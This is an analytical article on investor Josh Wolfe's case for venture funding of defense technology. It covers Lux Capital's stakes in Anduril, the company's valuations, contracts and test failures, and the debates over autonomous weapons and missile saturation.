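# Josh Wolfe's case for defense technology and Lux Capital's investment in Anduril

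## Josh Wolfe, Lux Capital and the investment in Anduril

Josh Wolfe is an American investor and a co-founder of Lux Capital, a New York venture capital firm that backs young companies in science, engineering and computing. In 2017 Lux took part in the first funding round of Anduril Industries, a Californian startup that now makes drones, missiles, uncrewed submarines and the software that directs them. Most venture firms avoided investing in weapons at the time. Wolfe has since argued that private investors should fund national-security startups, and that declining to do so is a moral failing.

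Wolfe grew up in Brooklyn, earned an economics degree at Cornell University and worked in investment banking before he and Peter Hebert founded Lux. The biography published with Lux Capital's *A Serious Investment in a Serious Company*, his announcement of the firm's stake in Anduril, lists $7 billion under management. *Despite disgusting descriptions of the IDF, the world still wants Israeli tech*, his 2025 interview with the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, gives the figure as $5 billion.

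### Venture funds and defense contracts

A venture capital firm pools money from institutions, such as university endowments and pension funds, and invests it in young private companies for a share of ownership. The institutions, called limited partners, leave the choice of investments to the firm's own partners, who are paid a yearly fee and a share of any profit, commonly a fifth. A fund usually lasts about ten years. Most of its companies return little, so its result depends on a few very large successes.

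Startups raise this money in rounds, starting with a seed round, then Series A, Series B and so on. One investor usually leads a round by negotiating the price, and others join on the same terms. The company's valuation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. If a company sells $5 billion of new shares at a valuation of $61 billion, including the new money, the buyers own about 8 percent of it and every earlier holder's percentage shrinks. The earlier holders' gains stay on paper until someone buys their shares or the company lists on a stock exchange.

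Weapons programs fit this timetable badly. The Pentagon buys most major systems from prime contractors, or primes, large companies such as Lockheed Martin that contract with it directly. Many of those purchases use cost-plus contracts, which repay the supplier's costs and add a fee, so the government carries most of the risk of overruns. Suppliers ultimately want a program of record, a purchase with its own continuing line in the defense budget, because trials and prototypes can stop at any time. Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, told Wolfe in Lux Capital's *The future of defense manufacturing with Anduril CEO Brian Schimpf*, a November 2024 conversation, that a fast American weapons program takes 12 years. That is longer than the life of a typical venture fund.

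### Anduril and its founders

Anduril has five founders. *Anduril Industries*, an admiring research memo by Harrison and Maini for the venture firm Contrary, traces the company to a 2014 retreat where Palmer Luckey met Trae Stephens. Luckey, then 22, had just sold the virtual-reality company Oculus to Facebook. Stephens was seeking defense startups for Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture firm. After two years he had found none he wanted to back, and he concluded that the country needed a new prime contractor. The two recruited Matt Grimm, Joseph Chen and Schimpf, who was head of engineering at the data-analysis company Palantir. Luckey was free to start Anduril because he had left Facebook. He says the company fired him for supporting Donald Trump, which Facebook denies.

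Under its founders' plan, Anduril develops a product with investors' money and then offers it to the military, whereas a prime contractor waits for the government to write requirements and pay for the work. Anduril's shareholders therefore bear the loss if the Pentagon does not buy. According to Harrison and Maini, as of 2025 the company spent more than 60 percent of its revenue on research and development, while the older primes spent single-digit percentages.

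Anduril's first products were surveillance towers for US Customs and Border Protection, which drew protests from immigrant-rights activists. The towers ran on Lattice, Anduril's software for combining sensor data and directing uncrewed systems, and the company has built nearly all its later products around it. Schimpf said Anduril won its first program of record, worth a quarter of a billion dollars, about two years after its founding. By late 2024 the company had around 4,000 employees and was working alongside General Atomics in the Air Force's program for an autonomous fighter aircraft. Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman had also competed for the work.

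### The first check

In 2017, investors had moral and social reasons to avoid defense, as well as commercial ones. Schimpf recalled constant protests against Palantir that year and said that any national-security work was controversial. Wolfe's announcement also describes technology companies that turned down military work when their employees objected. According to General Catalyst, a venture firm that joined Anduril's seed round, the consensus was that defense was a complex, slow market controlled by entrenched suppliers. Schimpf added that venture investors expected a startup to sell one product, preferably software on subscription, and had no idea how to price a company that meant to sell many kinds of hardware. In a statement carried by DFJ Growth's *Anduril Raises $5B Series H Funding Round*, he said that defense attracted little venture money when the company began.

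All of these recollections come from people who profited by going against the consensus, and their story is better if few others were willing to invest. Still, the commercial worry was reasonable, and an investor could have passed on Anduril in 2017 for that reason alone, without any view on the ethics of weapons.

According to TBPN Digest's *Josh Wolfe on defense tech bubble risks, sail drone's pivot to gray* (2025), an automated summary of an interview on a technology talk show, an Anduril co-founder told Wolfe at Balthazar, a New York restaurant, that he was starting a company with Luckey. Wolfe said he was in. He admitted that this conversation was all the due diligence (the checks investors normally make on a business before investing) he did. At the seed stage, there is often little to check beyond the founders.

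His partners were harder to persuade. Margaux MacColl's profile of Wolfe for The Information says he "battled his own firm's partners" over Anduril, and Calcalist reported that not all of them supported the deal. Neither account makes clear whether the doubters objected to weapons or to the business. The difference matters to Wolfe's later argument, which treats refusal as a moral choice.

Several firms could claim to be Anduril's first investor. Wolfe's official biography lists Anduril among companies in which Lux "has been the first investor", while his announcement claims only that Lux invested "from the very first round". According to the Wikipedia article *Anduril Industries*, Founders Fund seeded the company and Brian Singerman, then a partner there, led the seed round. Other accounts credit Ross Fubini of the venture firm XYZ with the first check. These accounts are mostly compatible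 if "first" means the first round, since a seed round can have one leader and many participants, and one of the participants may have paid before the leader did. In that sense, Lux was one of Anduril's first investors. The stronger claim that Lux invested before everyone else conflicts with the accounts crediting Fubini, and Lux did not lead the round.

Founders Fund also invested far more over time. Hornstein, in *Founders Fund Takes a Bigger Bite of Anduril*, calculated from financial documents that its total investment would reach at least $2.6 billion with the 2026 round.

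### The larger investment

Lux made a larger follow-on investment in Anduril in 2019 or 2020, at a valuation between roughly $1 billion and $1.9 billion. Wolfe's undated announcement says that the firm "invested very substantially in this most recent round", which could refer to either of two rounds. Fortune (2020) reported that Anduril raised about $200 million in July 2020 at a valuation of $1.9 billion, nearly double that of its previous round in September 2019, and named Lux among the investors. The 2020 round is therefore a natural reading, but nothing in Wolfe's text excludes the 2019 one. The biography printed with the announcement doesn't help to date it, because Lux has updated the biography to include much younger companies.

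In 2019, Wolfe spent two weeks with American soldiers in the Philippines, Thailand, Japan, Malaysia and Singapore at the invitation of the Special Operations Command. Afterwards, at the Pentagon, he told General Tony Thomas, who led the command, that the troops' equipment was badly out of date. Thomas later became a venture partner at Lux. The trip came two years after Lux's first investment in Anduril, so it could not have influenced that decision, but it may have strengthened Wolfe's case for the second investment.

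### Wolfe's influence on the company

Early investors often take a seat on a startup's board of directors, which hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves large transactions. The available evidence suggests that Wolfe has not had a seat on Anduril's board. A published biography omits Anduril from his directorships and says only that he "helped lead" the investment. LittleSis, a public database of business and political connections, names Hemant Taneja of General Catalyst as a board member and lists Wolfe only as an owner. *Anduril announces new advisory board* (Liang, 2021) does not include Wolfe on the company's panel of outside advisers, although that panel had no power to govern the company. Form D, the notice that a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission after a private share sale, would be stronger evidence because it names directors. Without it, a past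 seat remains possible, but the evidence does not support calling Wolfe a director.

Wolfe did have informal influence, most clearly with Dive Technologies, a Boston company that had built an autonomous underwater vehicle. Dive asked Lux for funding. Wolfe recalled telling its founders that the technology was great but that joining Anduril was "in their rational self-interest", since they would hold shares in a company with far more resources. Anduril bought Dive. Wolfe's advice may well have been sound, but he was not a neutral adviser, because Lux owned part of Anduril. Lux also owned part of Saildrone, which made uncrewed boats for a neighboring market, and its policy in defense was to back one company per category. Wolfe said openly that Lux often struggles to decide whether to fund a startup or leave it for Anduril to acquire.

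Before the purchase had closed, Schimpf said, his team proposed developing an underwater vehicle the size of a school bus with the Royal Australian Navy. Four months later the two sides had signed a $100 million co-development agreement, and the first hulls were in the water about 18 months after the first sketch. He expected production in mid-2025 and a program worth several billion dollars. According to the TBPN Digest summary, Anduril instead won a contract of more than $1 billion within 60 to 90 days for a vehicle called Orca. Orca is Boeing's submarine drone for the US Navy, so Schimpf's account is more reliable. Schimpf did not say what part Wolfe had played in the purchase; the account of Wolfe's role comes from Wolfe himself.

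### A projection from 2024

At the end of the same conversation, Wolfe said he expected Anduril to reach $3 billion to $5 billion in annual revenue. He thought investors would value it at ten times that revenue, making it a public company worth $30 billion to $50 billion "in the next few years". Schimpf agreed. Anduril's latest valuation was then $14 billion, from the August 2024 round recorded in Cooley's *Founders Fund Co-Leads Anduril's $1.5 Billion Series F* (2024), so Wolfe's forecast was between two and four times the company's existing valuation.

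Anduril's valuation passed his range within 18 months. The company raised a round at $30.5 billion in June 2025, when its valuation was nearly half Northrop Grumman's (Fortune, 2025). Its valuation was $61 billion in May 2026 (Jeans and Wang, 2026). In October 2026, Anduril let employees sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $90 billion (Dina, 2026).

| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Lead investors |
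|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | about $200 million | $1.9 billion | Andreessen Horowitz |
| August 2024 | $1.5 billion | $14 billion | Founders Fund, Sands Capital |
| June 2025 | $2.5 billion | $30.5 billion | Founders Fund |
| May 2026 | $5 billion | $61 billion | Thrive Capital, Andreessen Horowitz |
| October 2026 | none (employees sold up to $1.3 billion of existing shares) | about $90 billion | none |

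Anduril's revenue grew more slowly than its price. The company took in $2.2 billion in 2025, below the bottom of Wolfe's range, and his multiple of ten would have valued it at $22 billion. Investors in May 2026 paid nearly 28 times 2025 revenue, and the October price is about 41 times. 蕃新聞's *美軍事科技新創安杜里爾估值飆升 潛力 IPO 引市場矚目* (2026), a Taiwanese digest of foreign press reports, gives a 2026 forecast of $4.3 billion in revenue and an operating loss of about $1.2 billion. If that forecast holds, revenue will have reached Wolfe's figure within about two years, and the October price will still be 21 times revenue, more than double the multiple he assumed.

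Wolfe was therefore roughly right about sales and too cautious about what investors would pay for them. Lockheed Martin had $75 billion of revenue and $5 billion of profit in 2025. Its market value in July 2026 was $130 billion, less than twice that revenue. Anduril's investors are paying for growth the company has not yet achieved. The October price also comes from a thin market, in which less than 2 percent of the company was on offer.

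The remaining part of the forecast, that Anduril would go public, has not come true. Schimpf said in July 2026 that Anduril was in no hurry to list. In November its chief business officer, Matt Steckman, talked about going public within two years, but Salley (2026), in *Anduril says Wall Street is next*, noted that the company had filed no registration statement and named no underwriters. Lux's gain is very large on paper, but how much of it reaches the limited partners depends on the price at which Lux can eventually sell.

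### Lux's other defense investments

Lux had invested in companies whose technology had defense uses before Anduril. Wolfe's announcement lists several, including Saildrone, the satellite company Planet, the radar maker Echodyne and the artificial-intelligence company Primer. Many of these sold dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military customers. Anduril was a departure for Lux, and according to the TBPN Digest summary, Wolfe called it his first unapologetic bet on a company devoted purely to defense.

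Lux later invested in other defense companies, including Hadrian, which runs factories for aerospace and defense parts, and Kela, an Israeli startup that develops military operating systems and is also backed by venture firm Sequoia. Wolfe told Calcalist that by 2025 Lux had put more than $1 billion into defense technology. Lux had also raised a $200 million fund solely for defense, and some limited partners had asked to invest directly in Israeli defense companies alongside the firm. In January 2026, Lux raised $1.5 billion for a general fund that can also invest in defense.

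## Wolfe's case for venture funding of defense startups

Wolfe set out most of his argument in Lux Capital's announcement of its Anduril stake. He begins by arguing that American business owes much to American security. Lux's companies can recruit talent from abroad, raise money in mature capital markets, enforce patents and run long supply chains because the country is well defended. Many of the technologies they build on, including radar, semiconductors, lasers and GPS, came from military demand. Wolfe concludes that the people who defend the country should never have worse technology than their opponents.

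He then describes two changes that made the time right for a new company. Over about 20 years, foreign adversaries had closed the American lead in technology through espionage, heavy investment and scientific training. Leading American technology companies had also turned down military work when their employees protested. The older contractors could not fill the gap, because in Wolfe's view the best engineers want to work with other inventive engineers, not for firms that are often "bureaucratic, sclerotic and unimaginative". A startup that hired them would meet a national need and have a good chance of succeeding.

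The case for venture capital depends on the last step, about engineers. The earlier steps support having a well-equipped military, which taxpayers could fund through the existing prime contractors. Wolfe gives no figures on where engineers choose to work, although Anduril's rapid hiring fits his claim.

His point about technology companies has held up less well. Google employees did protest in 2018 against Project Maven, a military artificial-intelligence program. But the Pentagon's AI office has since awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each, according to *The Buyer Changed* (Wandzilak, 2026). Wolfe also blamed foreign information operations for some of the hostility to military work, but cited no evidence.

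### Outdated equipment and an "immoral stance"

Wolfe's evidence that American troops were badly equipped comes largely from his 2019 trip to Asia with special operations forces. The Information reported that in Thailand he watched soldiers struggle to transmit signals on clunky radios as they stormed staged criminal hideouts. In Malaysia, soldiers had built their own electric saws by strapping portable batteries to backpacks. He told Barron's, in *A Venture Capitalist on Investing in Science, China, and More*, that troops under thick jungle canopy in the Philippines had no satellite communication and could not see each other's positions on a map, which any family with iPhones can do.

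At the Pentagon afterwards, he compared the equipment to BlackBerrys in the age of the iPhone. He said an enemy mole would make sure nothing changed rather than bother to steal anything. He later gave Schimpf another example of delay as a weakness, in which the adversary puts an obstructive office clerk in charge of everything.

The trip is decent evidence that soldiers' communications and power supplies lagged behind consumer electronics. It provides little evidence about missiles, aircraft or submarines, which make up much of Anduril's business. General Thomas had also asked Wolfe to find out what was bad, so Wolfe was not taking a balanced sample.

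In his sharpest criticism of other investors, quoted by The Information in January 2023, Wolfe said that his industry still showed "indifference or partial disdain" toward the military-industrial complex, the network of armed forces, weapons makers and politicians that sustains military spending. "Personally, I think that's an immoral stance," he added. He was condemning an attitude, so his remark does not obviously apply to an investor who respects the military but thinks the Pentagon is a bad customer. To condemn that investor too, Wolfe would have to show that the country needs venture money specifically and that the money gets results.

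### The 2023 testimony

Wolfe made his case to Congress on July 26, 2023, at a hearing on competition with China (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Commanding Heights*, 2023). He said that a venture fund can make a bet of about ten years without knowing how it will turn out, and that "Government has to pair with us and do the same." He criticized short-term funding for defense programs and opposed cuts to the National Institutes of Health. He also said that none of Lux's companies would exist without decades of earlier work by scientists.

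Wolfe was therefore asking for private money to be invested alongside public money. Another witness, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, went further, arguing that government research, including work by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, lay behind the iPhone's main technologies and the self-driving car industry. The military origins of radar and GPS, which Wolfe cites in Lux's announcement, support her point at least as well as his.

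The committee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, asked whether Chinese industries that develop technology for the People's Liberation Army should have access to American capital. Wolfe said no. He said that investors who had invested in China a decade earlier probably meant well, and that many now held shares they could not sell, but that anyone making new investments there was making "a massive mistake".

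Wolfe also told the committee that Lux does not "put profit over principles". Later he said that Lux's partners are patriots who also want "great profits for our investors", and that they fund defense technology "because we think it's a great business". These statements are consistent as long as the patriotic investment is also the profitable one, and the promise to put principle first would affect Lux's decisions only when principle and profit conflict.

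Wolfe's own answers include two cases in which patriotism and profit conflict, so investors need moral pressure or government support to act in the national interest. American investors had gone into China "rationally", because there was money to be made, and he wanted "moral admonishment" to stop them. He also supported the Office of Strategic Capital, a Pentagon office meant to draw private money into national-security technology, and described how government support could make a "nominally unattractive investment" attractive by improving its returns.

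Wolfe did not name a profitable deal that Lux had refused on principle. The closest he came was a hypothetical, printed in Lux Capital's *Never Again*, about a cure for Alzheimer's disease that had been tested on a million Uyghurs. Anduril can't show whether Lux would give up profit for principle, because Lux has made a great deal of money on it, at least on paper. When Barron's asked why Lux had always avoided social media and consumer apps, Wolfe gave a commercial reason. He said established firms would have beaten Lux to the best deals, so it needed a niche that others had left alone. Defense was such a niche in 2017. His advice to Congress also favored his own portfolio. When he asked for longer-term defense funding, the companies he named were Anduril, Saildrone and Primer, all Lux investments. The advice may still be good, but it isn't evidence that Lux puts principle ahead of profit.

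### Who pays for development

Wolfe's practical argument is that Anduril's business model produces weapons faster. Suppose a new drone is expected to cost $100 million to develop but ends up costing $150 million. Under a cost-plus contract with a fixed fee of $8 million, the government pays $158 million and the supplier still earns its fee. If the drone never works, the government loses the money.

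A company that follows Anduril's model spends the $150 million itself and then offers the finished drone at a set price. The extra $50 million comes out of its profit, and if the Pentagon doesn't buy, the shareholders lose all $150 million. Wolfe told Calcalist that this approach was "very bold and risky".

Delay also hurts the startup more than the cost-plus supplier, which can charge its engineers' salaries to the government for as long as the program lasts. The startup has to pay its engineers from a shrinking bank balance until it makes a sale, and its investors cannot wait indefinitely. "We don't make any money until it actually works," Schimpf told Wolfe in Lux Capital's 2024 conversation.

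Schimpf blamed the primes' slowness mainly on the government. Officials write the requirements, companies bid to meet them, and design, prototyping and testing follow in sequence over 10 to 15 years. The primes also have more to lose from a public crash. Anduril's Roadrunner is a jet-powered interceptor that can land upright and fly again if it doesn't hit anything. The company developed it after one buyer said he would take the first 50, and Schimpf said Anduril had little else to go on.

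The two models differ less sharply in practice. Fixed-price deals have long been standard among established contractors too, as Fortune (2026) noted. Anduril also developed its large submarine drone jointly with the Australian navy, so its investors did not carry that risk alone. And the government still bears some of the cost of failure, because a company that pays for its own failed products has to recover the money by charging more for the ones that sell.

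The Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics for its autonomous fighter program at the same time, in April 2024, which allows a fairly direct comparison of their speed. Anduril's aircraft first flew 556 days after development began, according to Cushman in *Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA makes first flight*. That is quick for a military jet, although a first flight comes well before a weapon enters service. But General Atomics, a drone maker decades older than Anduril, flew its own aircraft about two months earlier, in August 2025. It later lost one in a crash. Sandboxx reported that both models had entered low-rate production.

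An Anduril spokesperson attributed the company's speed to a focus on the schedule, close work with the customer and a simple design. An older contractor can do all three, and General Atomics evidently did. The program therefore supports Wolfe's complaint about conventional procurement better than his claim that venture-backed companies are the remedy.

### Contracts won

Anduril has won enough major contracts to show that a startup can compete for them, contrary to the old view. In December 2025, Semafor listed Anduril's work on the autonomous fighter, a $2 billion anti-drone contract with US special forces, a $1.1 billion contract for Australia's underwater drones, and $159 million to develop a night-vision and mixed-reality system for the Army.

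The largest figure came in March 2026, when the Army signed an agreement with Anduril worth up to $20 billion over as long as ten years. The agreement replaced more than 120 separate purchasing arrangements, according to the U.S. Army (2026), and removed the markups other contractors had charged for passing on Anduril's products. The Army can now buy Lattice and other products at prices negotiated in advance. Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Awards $20B Anduril to Deploy Lattice AI Open Architecture* describes the contract as firm-fixed-price, which means Anduril bears any cost overruns.

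The $20 billion is a ceiling, and the Army commits money only when it places an order. Fortune reported a first new order of $87 million, less than half a percent of the maximum. If the Army spent the full amount over ten years, it would pay Anduril about $2 billion a year, close to the company's 2025 revenue.

Wolfe told Congress that he wanted "lots of startups" and lots of competition, because competition improves technology. The new agreement is also in some tension with that goal, because it lets the Army place orders with Anduril without holding a new competition each time. This saves months of paperwork, but it also gives Anduril some of the protection that the primes have long enjoyed.

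Defense startups as a group still receive very little of the Pentagon's money. Wandzilak reported Fortune's July 2026 finding that the 15 highest-valued ones together received less than 1 percent of Pentagon contract dollars. Axios' *Defense-tech diversifies as "voracious" investors pour in* (2026) cites a similar estimate of 0.5 percent for the NatSec100, a ranking of national-security startups. Wandzilak's employer, Alumni Ventures, backs 25 of those companies, so it would have little reason to understate their success. The primes, meanwhile, had record order backlogs in the second quarter of 2026, including $230 billion at Lockheed Martin and $289 billion at RTX.

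A share this small does not mean that the startups' products are bad, because Pentagon contracts also pay for fuel, health care, construction and the upkeep of ships and aircraft bought decades ago, and few startups compete for that work. Still, the small share means that venture funding has so far changed how the Pentagon buys from a few companies much more than it has changed where the money goes. Smaller firms told Inc. in 2026 that they had yet to feel the effects of the government's procurement reforms.

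Quantity is another weak point. The war with Iran ran down American weapons stocks in 2026, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A shrinking weapons stockpile is testing the Pentagon's sweeping new strategy* (2026) concluded that startups had shown they could make cheaper weapons but now had to produce them quickly at scale. Anduril tries to do this by designing weapons that ordinary factories can make. Schimpf said the company forms the outer body of its Barracuda missile the way manufacturers make acrylic bathtubs, so that many commercial suppliers could help in a war. Anduril is also building a 5-million-square-foot plant near Columbus, Ohio.

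### Failures in tests and in Ukraine

Two news organizations published investigations of Anduril's products within a day of each other in November 2025. The first was The Wall Street Journal's *'We Do Fail … a Lot'* (2025). TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* summarizes the incidents:

- More than a dozen drone boats failed during a Navy exercise off California in May 2025, and sailors warned of safety violations and possible loss of life.
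- A mechanical fault damaged the engine of Fury, Anduril's autonomous fighter, during a ground test that summer.
- An August test of the Anvil anti-drone system started a 22-acre fire in Oregon.
- Soldiers of Ukraine's security service found that Altius attack drones crashed and missed their targets, and stopped using them in 2024.

The second investigation, Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, drew on an Air Force test summary and more than a dozen interviews. That November, an Altius released from a plane over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida had plunged 8,000 feet into the ground, and another had spiraled down in a separate test. Anduril had also sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine early in the war, where Russian jamming hampered them. An updated model, Ghost X, spun out of control near soldiers during an Army exercise in Germany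 in January 2025.

Anduril answered in a blog post, quoted at length in Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company said "we do fail … a lot", and that a few isolated incidents meant little among the thousands of tests it runs each year. It said it had found and fixed the causes, and that the Ghost X flew successfully later in the same exercise. Thirteen Army units had flown the model for more than 1,200 hours in a year. Anduril also accused the press of cherry-picking, and Schimpf blamed established contractors for the bad coverage.

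The reply is persuasive about the test crashes. A company that tests early and often will break more prototypes than one that spends years on analysis first, and under Anduril's model its own investors usually pay for them. The Eglin crashes do not seem to have alarmed the Air Force, since the Pentagon announced another Altius purchase, worth up to $50 million, on the day of the demonstration. Without a failure rate, though, outsiders can't tell whether Anduril's record is normal. Its spokesperson said that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but gave no results for those flights, and Reuters could not establish how many had failed.

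Anduril's problems in Ukraine are harder to explain as testing, because the company had described Altius as ready for battle and its business model depends on selling products that already work. Anduril conceded that Altius and Ghost had struggled early in the war, and said that jamming had cut many drones' effective hit rates to between 10 and 15 percent. It kept engineers in the country and quickly redesigned Ghost based on what they learned, but soldiers had to rely on the earlier version in the meantime. Private funding moves the financial risk of development from taxpayers to shareholders, but soldiers still bear the physical risk of using an unfinished weapon.

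Later evidence on Altius is mixed. A British-led international fund ordered more of the drones for Ukraine in March 2025, after the security service had given up on them, and Britain's defense ministry said the Ukrainian navy was satisfied. Ukraine does not comment on how the drones perform.

### The predicted bubble

Wolfe expects many defense investments to fail. In May 2025 he predicted a bubble in the sector, according to TBPN Digest, and traced it to the way institutions invest. Some universities, endowments and hospital systems refuse on ethical grounds to invest in defense directly, but will put money into a fund of funds, which invests in venture funds that back weapons companies. Each layer makes it easier for the institutions to overlook the weapons. Wolfe expected too much money to reach too few credible companies, followed by fraud, crashes and collapsing valuations.

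He sounded more optimistic when Calcalist asked him about a bubble that same year. He called "this time it's different" the most dangerous phrase in investing, but said that this time he believed it. The two positions are compatible if he means that demand for defense technology will last but many of the companies won't. He did tell Calcalist that investors would lose money on the weaker companies.

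Venture firms put a record $19.8 billion into 262 defense deals in the first quarter of 2026, up from $5.7 billion in the same quarter of 2024, according to PitchBook figures in *The defense tech boom has become a bubble* (Garfinkle, 2026). Early-stage companies were selling shares at valuations of 17 to 50 times revenue, and sometimes more. Totals from the data company Crunchbase are much lower but also rose sharply, from $1.6 billion in 2020 to $9.6 billion in 2025 and $14.6 billion in the first five months of 2026 alone, according to Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026).

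The two counts differ mainly because defense technology has no agreed definition. PitchBook's total for the first half of 2026 was $35.4 billion, and its largest second-quarter deals included those of the chip company Groq and the fusion company Helion. Anduril's $5 billion round alone made up about a third of the money in both Crunchbase's five-month count and PitchBook's second-quarter count.

These totals support Wolfe's forecast of too much money, but they don't show that the money came from squeamish institutions investing at a distance. Lux's own limited partners asked to invest directly, which suggests that open enthusiasm matters too. Trae Stephens, the Anduril co-founder, gave Garfinkle a simpler explanation, which was that too many venture funds are competing for the same deals and the easiest way to win one is to offer a higher price. Schimpf agreed that there was "a bit of a bubble".

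The crash Wolfe predicted had not reached the largest private companies by late 2026, and Anduril's valuation was still rising in October. Investors in listed companies had become more doubtful. Wandzilak noted that a fund tracking American aerospace and defense shares had fallen about 12 percent since the war with Iran began, while the broader market rose.

The most exposed startups are those that have raised money at high valuations but have no production contracts. Stephens expects some of them to run short of cash and have to sell shares at a lower price than before. He also expects the sector to produce only a few big winners, as social media and private spaceflight did. In that case, most of the losses would fall on investors who invested late and missed those companies. Lux bought its first Anduril shares in 2017, so Wolfe can predict a crash and still expect to profit.

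## Autonomous weapons and deterrence

Wolfe's argument for defense startups depends partly on the kind of war he expects. He told Schimpf in Lux Capital's 2024 conversation that missiles help define modern militaries. People once threw rocks and spears, then fired guns, and now fire missiles, as they have in Ukraine, Israel, Lebanon and Yemen. He also stressed attritable systems, meaning drones and missiles cheap enough to lose in large numbers, and said that enough of them could saturate an adversary's defenses.

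Wolfe's case for a well-equipped military also assumes deterrence, which means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail or bring losses too great to justify it. In his announcement of the Anduril stake, he refers to giving American troops a "decisive advantage". Schimpf gives a more detailed account of how cheap weapons would deter an enemy.

### Wolfe's silence on human approval

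Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by a person. Many critics want a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each attack. Wolfe took no position on autonomous weapons or on that requirement in his conversation with Schimpf, in his 2023 testimony or in ChinaTalk's *Josh Wolfe on Elon and the Tech Right, R&D, and Parenting*, a June 2025 interview. He told ChinaTalk that defense was seeing a "huge shift toward autonomous systems", but he said this to explain why the market had changed.

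In the investment announcement, Wolfe wrote that Lux invested in Anduril partly to join the ethical debates that new technologies would bring. He hoped the firm would influence "how and where they may be responsibly used", but did not say what responsible use would be.

At the House Select Committee's hearing, Representative Seth Moulton worried that AI weapons could become more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Lindsay Gorman called for international ground rules. Moulton then asked Wolfe how American economic strength could help achieve what Gorman had described. Wolfe answered part of the question by talking about research budgets and keeping scientists in the country, both of which Gorman had also recommended, but he did not address the weapons.

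Wolfe may have been more specific in the Hidden Forces podcast *Disrupting the Battlefield*. Its second hour covers battlefield automation and AI in military planning, but transcripts are available only to subscribers.

Anduril's founders have been clearer, although they do not all describe the same safeguard. Trae Stephens told the journalist Kara Swisher, in an interview reposted as New York News Alert's *Trae Stephens on the Ethics of AI Warfare* (2023), "You want a human in the loop on these decisions." He was describing a drone that lets its operator see a target before striking it, and he argued that this would kill fewer civilians than mortar fire. Palmer Luckey told the CBS program *60 Minutes* in 2025 that all of Anduril's weapons have a kill switch. A human in the loop has to start an attack, whereas a kill switch only lets a person stop one. A weapon that relies on a kill switch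 may therefore still fire if the operator is distracted or the radio link fails.

### The case for many cheap weapons

Schimpf starts his argument with three changes in technology. In the early 2000s, he said, perhaps ten militaries had significant long-range missiles, but now Iran supplies such weapons to its allies and cheap drones can fly hundreds of miles. Sensors have become so common that large forces can rarely hide. Networks combine data from these sensors, so many weapons can soon target a ship that one sensor finds.

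Together these changes endanger forces built around a few expensive ships and bases. Schimpf said plans for a war over Taiwan keep American aircraft carriers thousands of miles away. A destroyer in the South China Sea might use up all its missiles defending itself and so achieve nothing by being there. He would rather have weapons that are numerous, dispersed and too cheap to be worth a costly missile. An enemy might see all 200,000 of them and still be unable to do much about it. The aim is to make victory look so uncertain that the enemy does not attack.

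The argument is strongest for forces that wait near the place they defend, such as missile launchers hidden along Taiwan's coast. It is weaker for American forces that have to cross the Pacific, because small drones have short ranges and the ships, aircraft and bases needed to bring them within range are large targets. Schimpf also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since Anduril sells cheap uncrewed weapons and does not make carriers or crewed fighters.

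The Pentagon had already accepted much of this reasoning. In August 2023 it announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of attritable autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger numbers. Anduril supplied some of the models. After two years the program had delivered hundreds of systems rather than the planned thousands, so it was unlikely to have much deterrent effect by then.

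### The fifteenth missile

Wolfe illustrated saturation with a ship that uses Aegis, the US Navy's air-defense system. If an enemy fires 14 missiles at it, the ship fires 28 interceptors, two at each missile. The fifteenth missile, he said, "is the one that can effectively kill you."

A ship with *n* interceptors that fires *s* of them at each incoming missile can engage *n*/*s* missiles. A hypothetical ship with 28 interceptors, fired in pairs, can therefore engage 14. An American destroyer has more than 90 launch tubes, but it also needs them for other weapons. It carries guns and jammers as a last defense.

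Wolfe's version assumes that two interceptors always stop a missile. If each interceptor instead hits with probability *p*, independently of the other, a missile survives both with probability (1 − *p*)², and the ship stops all 14 missiles with probability (1 − (1 − *p*)²)¹⁴.

| Hit rate of one interceptor | Chance a missile survives two | Average survivors out of 14 | Chance of stopping all 14 |
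|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3.5 | 2% |
| 70% | 9% | 1.3 | 27% |
| 90% | 1% | 0.1 | 87% |

If each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of hitting, the attacker probably doesn't need a fifteenth missile. The defender's odds are worse if both interceptors tend to fail for the same reason, such as jamming, and better if some of the attacker's missiles would have missed anyway.

The ship can also save interceptors by firing one, checking the result and firing a second only if the first missed. If each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of hitting, this uses an average of 1.3 per missile, so 28 would be enough for about 21 missiles. However, a fast missile that appears over the horizon may not leave time for a second shot.

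Cost matters because both sides can buy more weapons. The defender needs two more interceptors for each extra missile the attacker fires, so the attacker spends less whenever its weapon costs less than two interceptors. A Shahed, the Iranian attack drone that Russia also uses, costs roughly $35,000, and a Navy SM-2 interceptor costs about $2 million. Stopping one drone with two SM-2s would cost more than 100 times as much as the drone. That may still be worth it to save a destroyer that costs over $2 billion and carries about 300 people. But the ship will run out of interceptors long before the attacker runs out of money.

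Cheaper interceptors can reverse the result. Ukraine now shoots down Shaheds with small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. Even using two or three per target, it would spend less than Russia. These drones would not protect Wolfe's ship from the weapons he had in mind, because they are too slow to stop a ballistic missile or a fast anti-ship missile.

Saturation attacks favor whichever side is shooting at a few valuable targets. In an invasion of Taiwan, China would have to send crowded ships across the strait, and cheap missiles would help the defenders. But China could also saturate American bases in Japan and Guam, and it would gain by firing first, while the aircraft were still on the ground. If both sides expect to gain by striking first, each has more reason to attack in a crisis, so saturation can weaken deterrence as well as strengthen it.

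### Decisions made by software

Wolfe has not discussed human approval, but his preference for large numbers of drones leads toward autonomy. No military could train a pilot for each of 200,000 drones, so one person has to direct many. Jamming is another reason for autonomy, because a drone that loses contact with its operator has to turn back, crash or continue by itself. Russian jamming hampered Anduril's Ghost drones in Ukraine.

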